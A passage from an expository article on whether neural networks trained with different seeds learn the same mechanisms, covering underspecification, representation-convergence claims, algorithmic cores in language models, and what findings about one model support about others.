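| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26 percent |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100 percent |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0 percent |

Each row covers 100 seeds. The researchers suggest that the layer with larger starting weights develops first because it receives larger adjustments early in training. If the first layer learns to sort by itself, the second is unlikely to become useful. Most of the steered networks generalized as expected for their type, although making the second layer's starting weights too large sometimes worsened results on long lists.

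The 26 percent figure applies only to that setup, with numbers up to 128. Nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers up to 64, and most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. Wider networks were more often single-stage. Networks seem to use the second layer when the task is hard for the first layer alone.

Changing the training data can also steer a run, as Wang and Murfet (2026) did with the bracket task in *Patterning*. They used the local learning coefficient, which is low if many small changes to a network's weights leave its loss almost unchanged and high if few do. According to the theory they used, if training can reach two solutions with equal loss, it should favor the one with the lower coefficient. The theory describes an idealized form of learning, and they assume that ordinary training behaves similarly.

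They estimated how much each training string raised or lowered the coefficients for counting and nesting, then added more of the strings that affected the two differently. One new dataset had extra "almost nested" strings, such as (()))), which would be valid without the last two brackets. The other had extra "almost equal" strings, such as ))((((, whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two. Both rules reject all the added strings, so their labels didn't directly indicate which rule to learn.

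Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting. A score of 1 means that a network rejected all of them, as the nesting rule requires, and 0 means that it accepted all of them:

| Training data | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| With extra almost equal strings | 0.497 |

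The original scores formed two groups, so their mean of 0.310 doesn't describe a typical network. Most networks counted brackets and some checked nesting. With the extra almost nested strings, all 100 networks counted. With the extra almost equal strings, more networks checked nesting, but many still didn't.

The first change worked as the researchers intended, raising the coefficient for nesting and leaving the one for counting about the same. The second was meant to make counting harder, but it lowered the coefficients for both rules, and nesting's fell more. The method therefore predicted the direction of both shifts correctly but was wrong about how the second would happen.

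*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found a similar effect of data in English grammar. Its models turned statements into questions, which they could do by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, which is the correct rule. Training on more sentences with one clause in the middle of another led models to the correct rule. When the data supported competing rules, the results varied from seed to seed.

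### Underspecification

Researchers had seen this kind of disagreement years earlier in a practical language task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier added on top.

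On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of models gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average. A second test set contained sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear in both sentences will predict that it does. On examples of this type, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

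Only one of the harder set's six main categories produced such a wide range, the one in which a model that relies on shared words gives the wrong answer. The models disagreed much less on most other kinds of sentence, and would have looked nearly interchangeable if tested only on the other five categories.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, later found a sign of this difference without using the harder sentences. They mixed the weights of pairs of these models in various proportions and measured each mixture's loss on ordinary data. Mixtures of models with similar strategies had low loss, while mixtures of models with different strategies often had much higher loss. The models formed two clusters, one of which relied more on shared words.

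This test is convenient because it doesn't require a theory of what the models might be doing wrong. However, all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights. When two networks start from unrelated weights, they can mix badly just because their neurons are in a different order.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the procedure then selects for the models that will also work on other kinds of data, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which model it returns.

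They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Data from this stage determine that difference but not β and D separately. For example, here are two epidemics that look the same at first:

| β | D | Early growth per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
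|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 30 percent |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 5 percent |

A program that fits β and D to the early data can return either pair, depending on where its search starts. More early data wouldn't distinguish between the two pairs, but data on how long patients stay infectious would.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where retraining gives models that fail in different ways, from a fault in the data that affects every model. In one set of skin lesion photographs, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they considered cancerous. Any model that scores well on those photographs will probably use the ink, so retraining with a new seed won't help.

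To test for underspecification, researchers retrain a model several times with small changes, such as a new seed, and confirm that all the versions do about equally well on ordinary held-out data. They then apply stress tests, which can compare results across subgroups of people, use data from a different source, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes as it should. If the versions differ widely and systematically on a stress test, the training procedure does not determine that aspect of the model's behavior.

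"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports underspecification in every application it examined, including image recognition, medical imaging and language. Its genetics experiment used 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from different but closely correlated genetic markers. The models were about equally accurate for British people in a large medical database. Their accuracy varied much more for non-British people, and the correlation between the models' accuracy rankings in the two groups was only 0.135.

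### What researchers have found since

Later studies have found the same pattern in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model on audiobook recordings with six seeds. The resulting models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied set of recordings. The seed that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

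All six runs began from the same weights, so the starting weights can't explain the variation between them. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, removed only some of that variation. The order of the data probably explains much of the rest, but Ginjala and colleagues couldn't rule out small hardware effects.

They also found that a larger and more varied training set reduced the differences between seeds. More data alone doesn't seem to be enough, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobooks increased the variation on their main measure of fairness between ethnic groups. Training for three passes through the data instead of one didn't reduce it either.

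The seed can affect safety test results too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on groups of five models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the score for harmful answers was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap may be due to the random sampling used to generate the answers.

Small gaps between seeds often mean very little. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), researchers fine-tuned the smaller of two BERT models 1,000 times. The standard deviation of its error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples, so most of the variation came from the particular examples in the test set. The ranges that McCoy and colleagues and Ginjala and colleagues found are much too wide to explain this way.

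Two models with the same accuracy can also disagree on familiar inputs. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* reports this for pairs of small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence.

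The disagreement of about 3 percent comes from the 16 of 20 pairs that matched in accuracy, with both networks scoring at least 97 percent and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. After 10,000 shared training steps, the average error rates across all 20 pairs were about 1.4 and 1.5 percent, and the networks disagreed on 2.7 percent of the pictures. Two networks can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so a disagreement rate close to the sum of their error rates suggests that they made mostly different mistakes.

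The disagreement was still 2.9 percent after 50,000 shared steps in the five pairs that trained for that long. But the study didn't include pairs that differed only in seed, so it is hard to tell whether the order of the early lessons caused more disagreement than a change of seed would have. The study also measured disagreement on ordinary test pictures, so it doesn't show how the networks would differ on unusual ones.

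Language models trained from different seeds also disagree more on some inputs than on others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found less agreement on rare words than on common ones.

### Differences that no input reveals

Some differences between mechanisms never change the answers, such as those between the two ReLU formulas for |x| or between clock networks with different frequencies. Someone who only wants to predict the answers can ignore them. They can also ignore the pizza algorithm's weakness on nearly opposite pairs, as long as the network has enough circles to compensate for it.

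These differences can still matter to someone who plans to change the network, for example by removing a frequency. Further training can also bring out a difference that the available tests didn't show.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in seed, and their final losses were within 5 percent of each other. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

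On new questions of the same kind, the typical network was right 89 percent of the time. On questions that mixed cities from the two regions, each network's best accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Neither the original loss nor the accuracy on familiar questions was a good predictor of which networks would do well. Repeating the fine-tuning with a new seed usually made much less difference than repeating the original training.

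Yang and Park then tested whether the networks' internal maps of the cities were the cause. They trained the activations of two networks that had done badly to match those of one of the best. After fine-tuning, the two networks' accuracy on mixed questions was 28 and 27 percent. Training them to copy the better network's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7 percent.

This is good evidence that the internal representation caused much of the difference. The comparison with copying outputs is a little less conclusive because the copies were imperfect. The networks' top predictions matched those of the better network 81 percent of the time before the copying and only 83 to 84 percent afterwards. In two Pythia models, copying activations from a strong seed to a weak one also improved performance on questions that required combining two facts.

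### Tests that find the differences that matter

To predict a model's answers, researchers need to know whether its mechanism will fail on inputs it is likely to receive in use. For example, a single-stage sorting network works well on short lists of widely spaced numbers but poorly on long lists, and its training accuracy does not reveal this.

The most direct test uses inputs on which the possible solutions would give different answers. The string )( distinguishes counting brackets from checking their nesting, and consecutive numbers distinguish the two kinds of sorting network. A few such inputs can be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones, but researchers have to guess the possible solutions first. For example, they would have to suspect that a model looks only at the first bracket before designing a test for that rule.

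Retraining with new seeds requires less foresight, because researchers can give all the versions a wide range of inputs and look for disagreements, even without knowing the correct answers. These disagreements show where the training data did not determine the behavior, and they can suggest what the competing solutions are. The main drawbacks are the extra training runs and the need for inputs varied enough to expose the disagreements.

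Examining networks' internals can help when the inputs that would reveal their differences are unavailable. Removing a layer, looking at attention patterns, and mixing weights all separated networks using only ordinary data. But researchers knew what the results meant because they had also tested many of the networks on new inputs. Applying the same interpretation to another task is risky, since the networks that used both layers were the better ones at sorting but the worse ones at finding a minimum.

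Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every seed can learn the same unintended rule. All the one-layer bracket networks trained with weight decay learned to count brackets. If a developer had wanted them to check nesting, each network retrained with a new seed would have given the same wrong answer to )(.

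## Whether language models converge more than small networks

Researchers have found different mechanisms mostly in networks trained on one narrow task, such as adding modulo 59 or sorting a list. A language model has to handle grammar, arithmetic, geography and thousands of other things with one set of weights. A mechanism that works for one task may interfere with another, so there may be fewer ways to do all of them well. If so, the variety among small networks is a poor guide to the variety among language models, and a finding about one language model should apply to others more often than a finding about one modular addition network does.

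### The argument for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the best-known case for this. They propose that networks trained on different data, even on pictures and on text, are converging toward one shared representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name comes from Plato, who compared the things people see to shadows of a deeper reality. They give three reasons:

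1. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few.
2. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to be able to reach the best solution.
3. Training favors simple solutions, and this bias may be stronger in larger networks.

The argument depends on the third reason, the bias toward simple solutions. A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, so without that bias, larger networks might vary more. The argument also covers only systems that do many tasks. Huh and colleagues expect that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts that have little in common, so the clock and pizza algorithms aren't evidence against their argument.

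They also derive the result for an idealized world, in which every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. The network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations that don't. The best such network represents two observations, a and b, so that

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

Here f(a) is the list of activations for a, the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If rain and umbrellas occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 3, whether the network learns from pictures or sentences.

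The formula determines only these products. Rotating all the lists in the same way leaves every product unchanged, so the derivation gives no reason to expect two networks to have the same neurons. The derivation also concerns how a network arranges its inputs, not the steps it takes from an input to an answer.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations. They then compared language models with image models, using about a thousand Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the image model represented most similarly and the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. They then counted how many of the ten pictures matched the ten captions. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was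 only about 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 matches out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

### What the similarity scores measure

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the agreement is weaker than it looked. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some common similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. One cause is that wider models have more activations. When there are many activations and few examples, some activations in one model correlate with some in the other by chance, and these correlations raise the score. For several popular measures, the score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of activations divided by the number of examples.

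The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the examples, so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and repeating the procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted a score only if it was well above the shuffled scores. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Different models still had the same examples as neighbors, but the distances between those neighbors didn't match.

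The correction also matters for claims about seeds. Huh and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger image networks resemble one another more than smaller ones do, but width alone could produce that pattern.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questions the agreement on neighbors. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car, so two models can agree because they have no other car to choose. In a collection of millions, an image model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model may pick a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed level only when they kept the number of neighbors at 1 percent of the collection, which tests little more than whether the models agree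 on broad categories.

They also tested 55 language models, many newer than those in the original study. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models were no closer to image models than earlier models had been, but the trend toward greater similarity partly continued on two simpler language benchmarks.

Koepke and colleagues found much more agreement between models of the same kind. In the enlarged collections, pairs of language models and pairs of image models still shared between 35 and 62 percent of their neighbors. Six language models from different families also ranked the similarities among captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Some of this agreement may come from the captions themselves, since almost any model would probably place two captions with many words in common close together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*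 (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the model and the data it receives, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations agree.

None of these scores can show that two models share a mechanism. The clock and pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues both arranged numbers in circles, so their embeddings could score as very similar even though the networks combined the numbers differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection, that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing.

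### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman looks for agreement in the parts of a model that affect its answers, which makes the results more relevant to mechanisms. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a layer's activations that is both necessary and sufficient for a task. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on many inputs and record the layer's activations.
2. For each input, calculate how much the relevant outputs would change if each activation changed slightly.
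3. Rank directions by combining how much the activations vary along them with how strongly the outputs respond, and keep the top few as the core.
4. Run the model with only the core, and then with everything except the core.

Step 3 gives a direction a low rank if activations don't vary along it or if changes along it don't affect the outputs. With the activations in a matrix H and the sensitivities in a matrix J, the method takes the singular value decomposition of HJᵀ, which splits this product into independent patterns ordered by strength. It then uses Hᵀ to map the strongest patterns back into the layer.

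To find out what a core computes, Schiffman fits a linear operator, a matrix that predicts one state of the core from another. The matrix's eigenvalues describe how applying it repeatedly changes the state, for example by shrinking or rotating it. The eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so Schiffman can compare them across models.

The simplest test used three networks trained from different seeds on a four-state Markov chain. At each step, the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next. Each network had a three-dimensional core in a 64-dimensional layer. Accuracy stayed at 0.748 with only the core and fell to between 0.24 and 0.26, about chance, without it.

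The cores lay in almost unrelated directions. Their overlap was about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical, and random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would average about 0.05 (3/64). But Schiffman also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of one core's coordinates that best match weighted sums of the other's. The three correlations for each pair of networks averaged about 0.98. The operators' eigenvalues also matched the chain's almost exactly.

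Most of this seemingly striking convergence follows from the models predicting well. The chain's next state depends only on its current state, so a good model has to make four different predictions. These differ from one another in three independent ways, so the layer that feeds the final linear step needs at least three dimensions.

The high correlations follow almost as directly. Suppose each core contains one point for each of the four states. As long as the four points don't lie in a plane, a linear map and a shift can carry them exactly onto the four points of any other such core, wherever those are, so the correlations would all be 1. The best linear prediction of the next point would also have the chain's eigenvalues, because the chain's probabilities determine where the next point will be. Two networks could therefore compute the current state in quite different ways and still pass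 these tests.

Schiffman's control experiments, on twelve seeds, show how high the correlations can be without a shared core:

| Three-dimensional subspace | First correlation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions in trained networks | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Cores extracted from untrained networks | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Only the third correlation clearly separates these from the real cores, where it was 0.95. Schiffman also searched the full layers for the directions that correlated best across seeds. Those directions were neither necessary nor sufficient for the task, so a strong match between two models doesn't show that either uses the matching part.

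### Cores for modular addition

Modular addition allows more variation between seeds. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53 and fitted an operator that maps the core's state for each answer to its state for the next. When the networks grokked, the operators' eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, so the operators rotated the state without shrinking it. The method found these rotations without assuming waves or circles in advance. But the rotations, which correspond to the frequencies of the clock algorithm, differed between seeds in both number and frequency.

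Longer training enlarged the cores from about 15 dimensions to about 50, as long as weight decay stayed on. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but ruining performance required removing many more. Schiffman attributes this to weight decay penalizing the squares of the weights. If one rotation of strength 1 gives the right answer enough of a lead, the penalty is 1² = 1. Four rotations of strength ¼ give about the same lead, with a total penalty of only 4 × (¼)² = ¼.

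This could make seeds more alike, because networks that use every frequency can't differ in which ones they use. Schiffman reports that the operators came close to using all 26 possible rotations. However, this count is weaker evidence of redundancy once a core has about 50 dimensions. The 53 average states, one for each answer, can span at most 52 dimensions. If they span all 52, there is always a linear operator that takes each state to the next, and it always contains all 26 rotations. The growth of the core is therefore better evidence of redundancy than the number of rotations. Tan and colleagues argue instead that weight decay favors a single circle, so the effect probably depends on the architecture and training settings.

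### Cores in six language models

Schiffman then applied the method to GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, which range from 124 million to 32 billion weights. All six differ in size and come from four families, so the results apply to comparisons across sizes and families, not across seeds.

The first task was subject–verb agreement. In "The key to the cabinets", the verb has to agree with "key", although "cabinets" is closer. Schiffman scored each prompt by how much the model favored "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". The table gives the chance that a plural prompt gets a higher score than a singular one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is always the wrong way round:

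| Intervention | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Keep only the core | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Remove the core | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Reverse the core | 0.02 to 0.09 |

In every model, the core was a single direction. Removing it made the models less accurate than guessing, probably because the rest of the model then matched the verb to the nearer noun, which differed in number from the subject. Reversing the direction during free text generation produced phrases such as "all men is created equal" and also affected verbs that Schiffman had not used to find the core.

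Positions along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between families. As with the Markov chain, some of this correlation follows from the behavior itself. The cores were all in the last eighth of the layers, where a model that chooses the right verb must already represent in some form whether the subject is singular or plural. In GPT-2 Large, the core was in the final layer, where the score is a weighted sum of the activations, so only one direction could affect it.

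Schiffman points out that several directions could have mattered in the other models, because their remaining layers are nonlinear. The correlations also stayed positive after Schiffman controlled for whether each noun was singular or plural. Also controlling for the models' verb scores would show whether the cores share anything beyond the behavior. Even then, a shared direction near the output wouldn't show that the models find the subject in the same way.

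The second task was indirect-object identification, the one with Mary and John. A core at the last word was sufficient but not necessary, so Schiffman extracted two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last word. Their combined size ranged from 16 dimensions in GPT-2 Small to 143 in Gemma-2. On new sentences, reversing either core made the models choose the wrong name, and removing both reduced the models' accuracy to near chance.

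Schiffman replaced the core at the repeated name in each model, and an operator fitted to that model predicted 61 to 87 percent of the resulting change at the last word. After a linear translation between the models' cores, an operator from one model explained on average 60 percent of the change in another, compared with 77 percent for that other model's own operator. When the translation used mismatched prompts, the transferred operator explained about zero.

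This is the strongest evidence here for a shared mechanism, because it concerns an intermediate step and predicts the effects of interventions. But the translation could succeed whenever both models hold the same information at the same two places, even if different attention heads carry it from one place to the other. Sun and Toneva found little similarity between GPT-2 and Pythia models on this task. Both results can be right, because they involve different model families and a core is a coarser description than a circuit.

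### Different answers for different properties

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) splits the question of universality into three and finds that the answers differ. Wilam compared two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust, such as loops and imports. For each element, Wilam found the neurons that were active in every prompt containing it, then discarded those that were also active when the same keyword appeared elsewhere, such as "for" in a comment. The share of neurons that remained measures how much of the circuitry is specific to the element.

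The elements with the most specific circuitry were largely the same in Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share of specific circuitry peaked in different layers for both languages, around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. This circuitry also built up differently across the layers. For a group of simple Python keywords, Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

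The agreement on "what" doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because two models can devote a similar share of their neurons to loops without processing loops in the same way. Wilam also finds that the share depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, which is a property of the programming language and so is the same for both models. The measured differences in "where" and "how" may be affected by the method, because Wilam used the same fixed threshold to count neurons as active in both models, and typical activations may be larger in one than in the other. Wilam acknowledges that comparing only two models can't show whether the differences come from the training data, the architecture or the starting weights.

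In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly find support for the claim that attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models, but only fragile evidence that representations converge on one shared form.

### Changing only the seed or the size

Studies that keep the training text and architecture the same test the effect of seeds more directly. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models with different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently had a counterpart active on the same inputs. Most of these had a clear interpretation, and some had recognizable functions, such as switching off an attention head or making the model's next prediction more or less certain.

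In this kind of study, a neuron counts as universal only if its correlation with a neuron in the other model is much higher than its correlation with a random mixture of that model's neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which uses the same approach, requires a difference of 0.5. The low percentage shows that most individual neurons did not recur, even with richer training. The models' mechanisms could still be the same, because two models can spread the same feature over different combinations of neurons.

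*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared four seeds of a much smaller model, with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. To estimate how each head affects the prediction of a given token, the researchers checked whether small changes to the head that raise the model's overall loss also make that token less likely. This gave 16 numbers for each token in its context, one per head. They then drew maps on which tokens with similar numbers lie close together.

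The four maps looked very similar. Word endings, numbers and repeated sequences occupied the same regions in each, and the regions formed in roughly the same way during training. The heads behind the predictions were not the same:

| Seed | Previous-token heads, first layer | Induction heads, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

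Relabeling the heads could remove the differences in how they are numbered, but two seeds would still have two induction heads and two would have one. The seeds also developed differently during training. A group of tokens that follow long runs of spaces separated from the rest of the map in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4.

The similar maps are weaker evidence of a shared organization than they appear. In the seed that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, a single direction accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the numbers. That direction reflects whether the heads as a group support or suppress a token, which may depend mostly on the token and its context, and these were the same for every seed.

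Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that circuits in Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text, formed after similar amounts of training and carried out similar algorithms, even when the heads involved changed. This fits Trott's finding that previous-token heads in Pythia appear at a consistent point in training but not always in the same layer. The argument for convergence predicts that larger models agree more across seeds, which neither result shows.

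### Shared training text

Language models may resemble one another because their developers train them on many of the same websites, books and code. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. Models that differ only in seed usually train on all the same text.

The derivation by Huh and colleagues is compatible with this explanation. Their idealized network learns which observations occur together in its data. Two networks trained on the same data should therefore converge even if the data misrepresent the world. If many websites repeat the same false claim, models trained on them may represent it the same way.

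Apart from shared text, models can be alike because researchers have similar goals and use similar hardware, as Huh and colleagues note. Nearly all the language models compared here are transformers trained to predict the next token, and researchers tested them on the same prompts.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on two bodies of text, with several seeds for each combination of size and text. One body might consist of news and reference works and the other of fiction and conversation. Two random halves of the web would not work, because their statistics would be nearly identical. Researchers would then compare how the models produce a behavior that can be learned from either body, such as subject–verb agreement, using only models that perform it equally well.

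| Models compared | If richer tasks leave fewer solutions | If shared text causes the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, different seeds | Agreement rises with size | Agreement is high and may rise with size |
| Different text, different seeds | Agreement rises with size to almost the same level | Agreement stays much lower |

The measure should test whether models share a mechanism, not only whether they give the same answers. Researchers could use unrelated text to fit a linear map between the middle layers of two models, use the map to move activations from one model into the other, and check whether the answer changes as expected. They would also need the usual controls for comparing seeds, which are to repeat the analysis on one model and to test two models whose mechanisms are known to differ.

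A smaller experiment could test the first reason given by Huh and colleagues, that more tasks leave fewer solutions. Chughtai and colleagues could list every representation available to a network that combines permutations, and they found that the ones a network learned varied with the seed. Researchers could train networks of a fixed size on that task alone and then together with two, four or eight others, with many seeds each time. If the learned representations varied less across seeds as the number of tasks grew, the result would directly support the argument. Varying the network size while keeping the tasks fixed would then show whether capacity has a separate effect.

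## What a finding about one model supports about another

How far a finding about one model applies to others, including future models, depends partly on how many different mechanisms can produce the behavior.

### Kim's jade argument

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that multiple realization undermines this kind of inference. His example was jade, which is two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists find that a thousand pieces of jade are all green, then learn that every piece was jadeite. They have good evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they can't conclude that jade in general is green. Philosophers call a property projectible if the examined cases that have it support conclusions about the unexamined ones. Kim thought jade is not projectible, and that pain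 isn't either if its physical bases in humans, reptiles and Martians are very different.

Networks that sort lists of 16 numbers perfectly can be single-stage or two-stage, just as jade can be either of two minerals. Single-stage networks make more mistakes on longer lists, so someone who had studied only those would wrongly expect every such network to do the same.

One reply is that different realizations may still share the properties that matter. Jadeite and nephrite are both tough enough to carve, so a carver can safely generalize from one to the other. Ned Block argued in 1997 that there are limits on how different the realizations can be. Anything that talks in the real world, for example, needs a lot more structure than the teacups that talk in Disney films. Similarly, clock networks use different frequencies, but each one depends on the frequencies it uses.

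This reply seems right, but researchers can't use it to determine in advance which properties are shared. The carver knows that toughness carries over from one mineral to the other because people have carved both. Similarly, researchers need to examine more than one training run to learn which properties carry over between neural networks.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a researcher examines n runs and finds the same mechanism in all of them. If a share q of all runs are exceptions, the chance that n independent runs include none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for q gives the 95 percent upper bound on the share of exceptions:

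q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs examined, with no exception | Upper bound on the share of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 4 | 53 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 9 | 28 percent |
| 50 | 5.8 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

Nanda and colleagues trained five modular addition networks, and all five used the clock algorithm. That result alone is compatible with up to 45 percent of such networks using a different algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues did not see the six-dimensional representation in any of their 50 additional runs, so it probably appears in fewer than 6 percent of runs with those settings.

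The bound is a worst case, and a best guess would be lower. If we start by treating every possible share of exceptions as equally likely, then after n runs without an exception, the chance that the next run is one is 1/(n + 2). That is a third after one run, a sixth after four and about 2 percent after fifty. Someone who finds strong universality plausible would start with a much lower estimate, and a single run gives little evidence about which starting estimate is right.

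The calculation also assumes that the model we want to know about comes from the same population as the runs we examined. If those runs all used one architecture, one dataset and one set of training settings, the bound applies to new seeds of that setup, but not to a later model trained differently. Trott points out that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be. He compares the problem to one in cognitive science, where English speakers from Western, industrialized countries have long been overrepresented in research.

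Independent cases can also be hard to count. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested 110 ordered pairs of language models, but the pairs came from only 11 models in five families. If models in the same family tend to be alike, the n in the formula is closer to 5 than to 110. They partly allowed for this by resampling models instead of pairs, which made their error ranges two to three times wider.

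### Dispositions without a common basis

In *Three Theses about Dispositions* (1982), Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued that a disposition is distinct from its causal basis. One object might be fragile because of how its molecules bond and another because of its crystal structure. Fragility can't be identical to both properties, because they are different, and there is no good reason to pick one. They still held that every disposition has a causal basis.

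Their argument requires only that the same disposition can have different bases. Networks trained from different seeds show that this can happen even when the training procedure is the same. For example, Chughtai and colleagues trained four transformers on permutations of five objects. All four were disposed to combine permutations correctly, but they did not all rely on the same representation.

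The same could be true of a goal. Suppose four networks, trained to play the same game from different seeds, all head for a coin wherever it is placed. Each has internal properties that make it do this, but there may be no single property that does so in all four. A researcher who finds the properties responsible in the first network has explained why that network seeks the coin, but not what coin-seeking consists of in general. Removing the same properties from the second network may have no effect. The four networks may not even share the disposition to seek the coin, since networks that behave the same on familiar inputs can behave differently on new ones.

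A coarser description might restore a common basis. For example, Schiffman's Markov-chain networks all had a three-dimensional core that held the current state of the chain. One could call that core the basis in every network, although it lay in different directions in each.

However, the description can't be too coarse. "Whatever internal property makes the network head for the coin" applies to all four seeds, but only because it restates the disposition. A useful description would let researchers predict where to find the disposition's basis in a model they haven't studied. They can test such a description by finding a direction in one model, working out the corresponding direction in another, and checking whether it has the same effect.

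### Fine-tuned versions of one model

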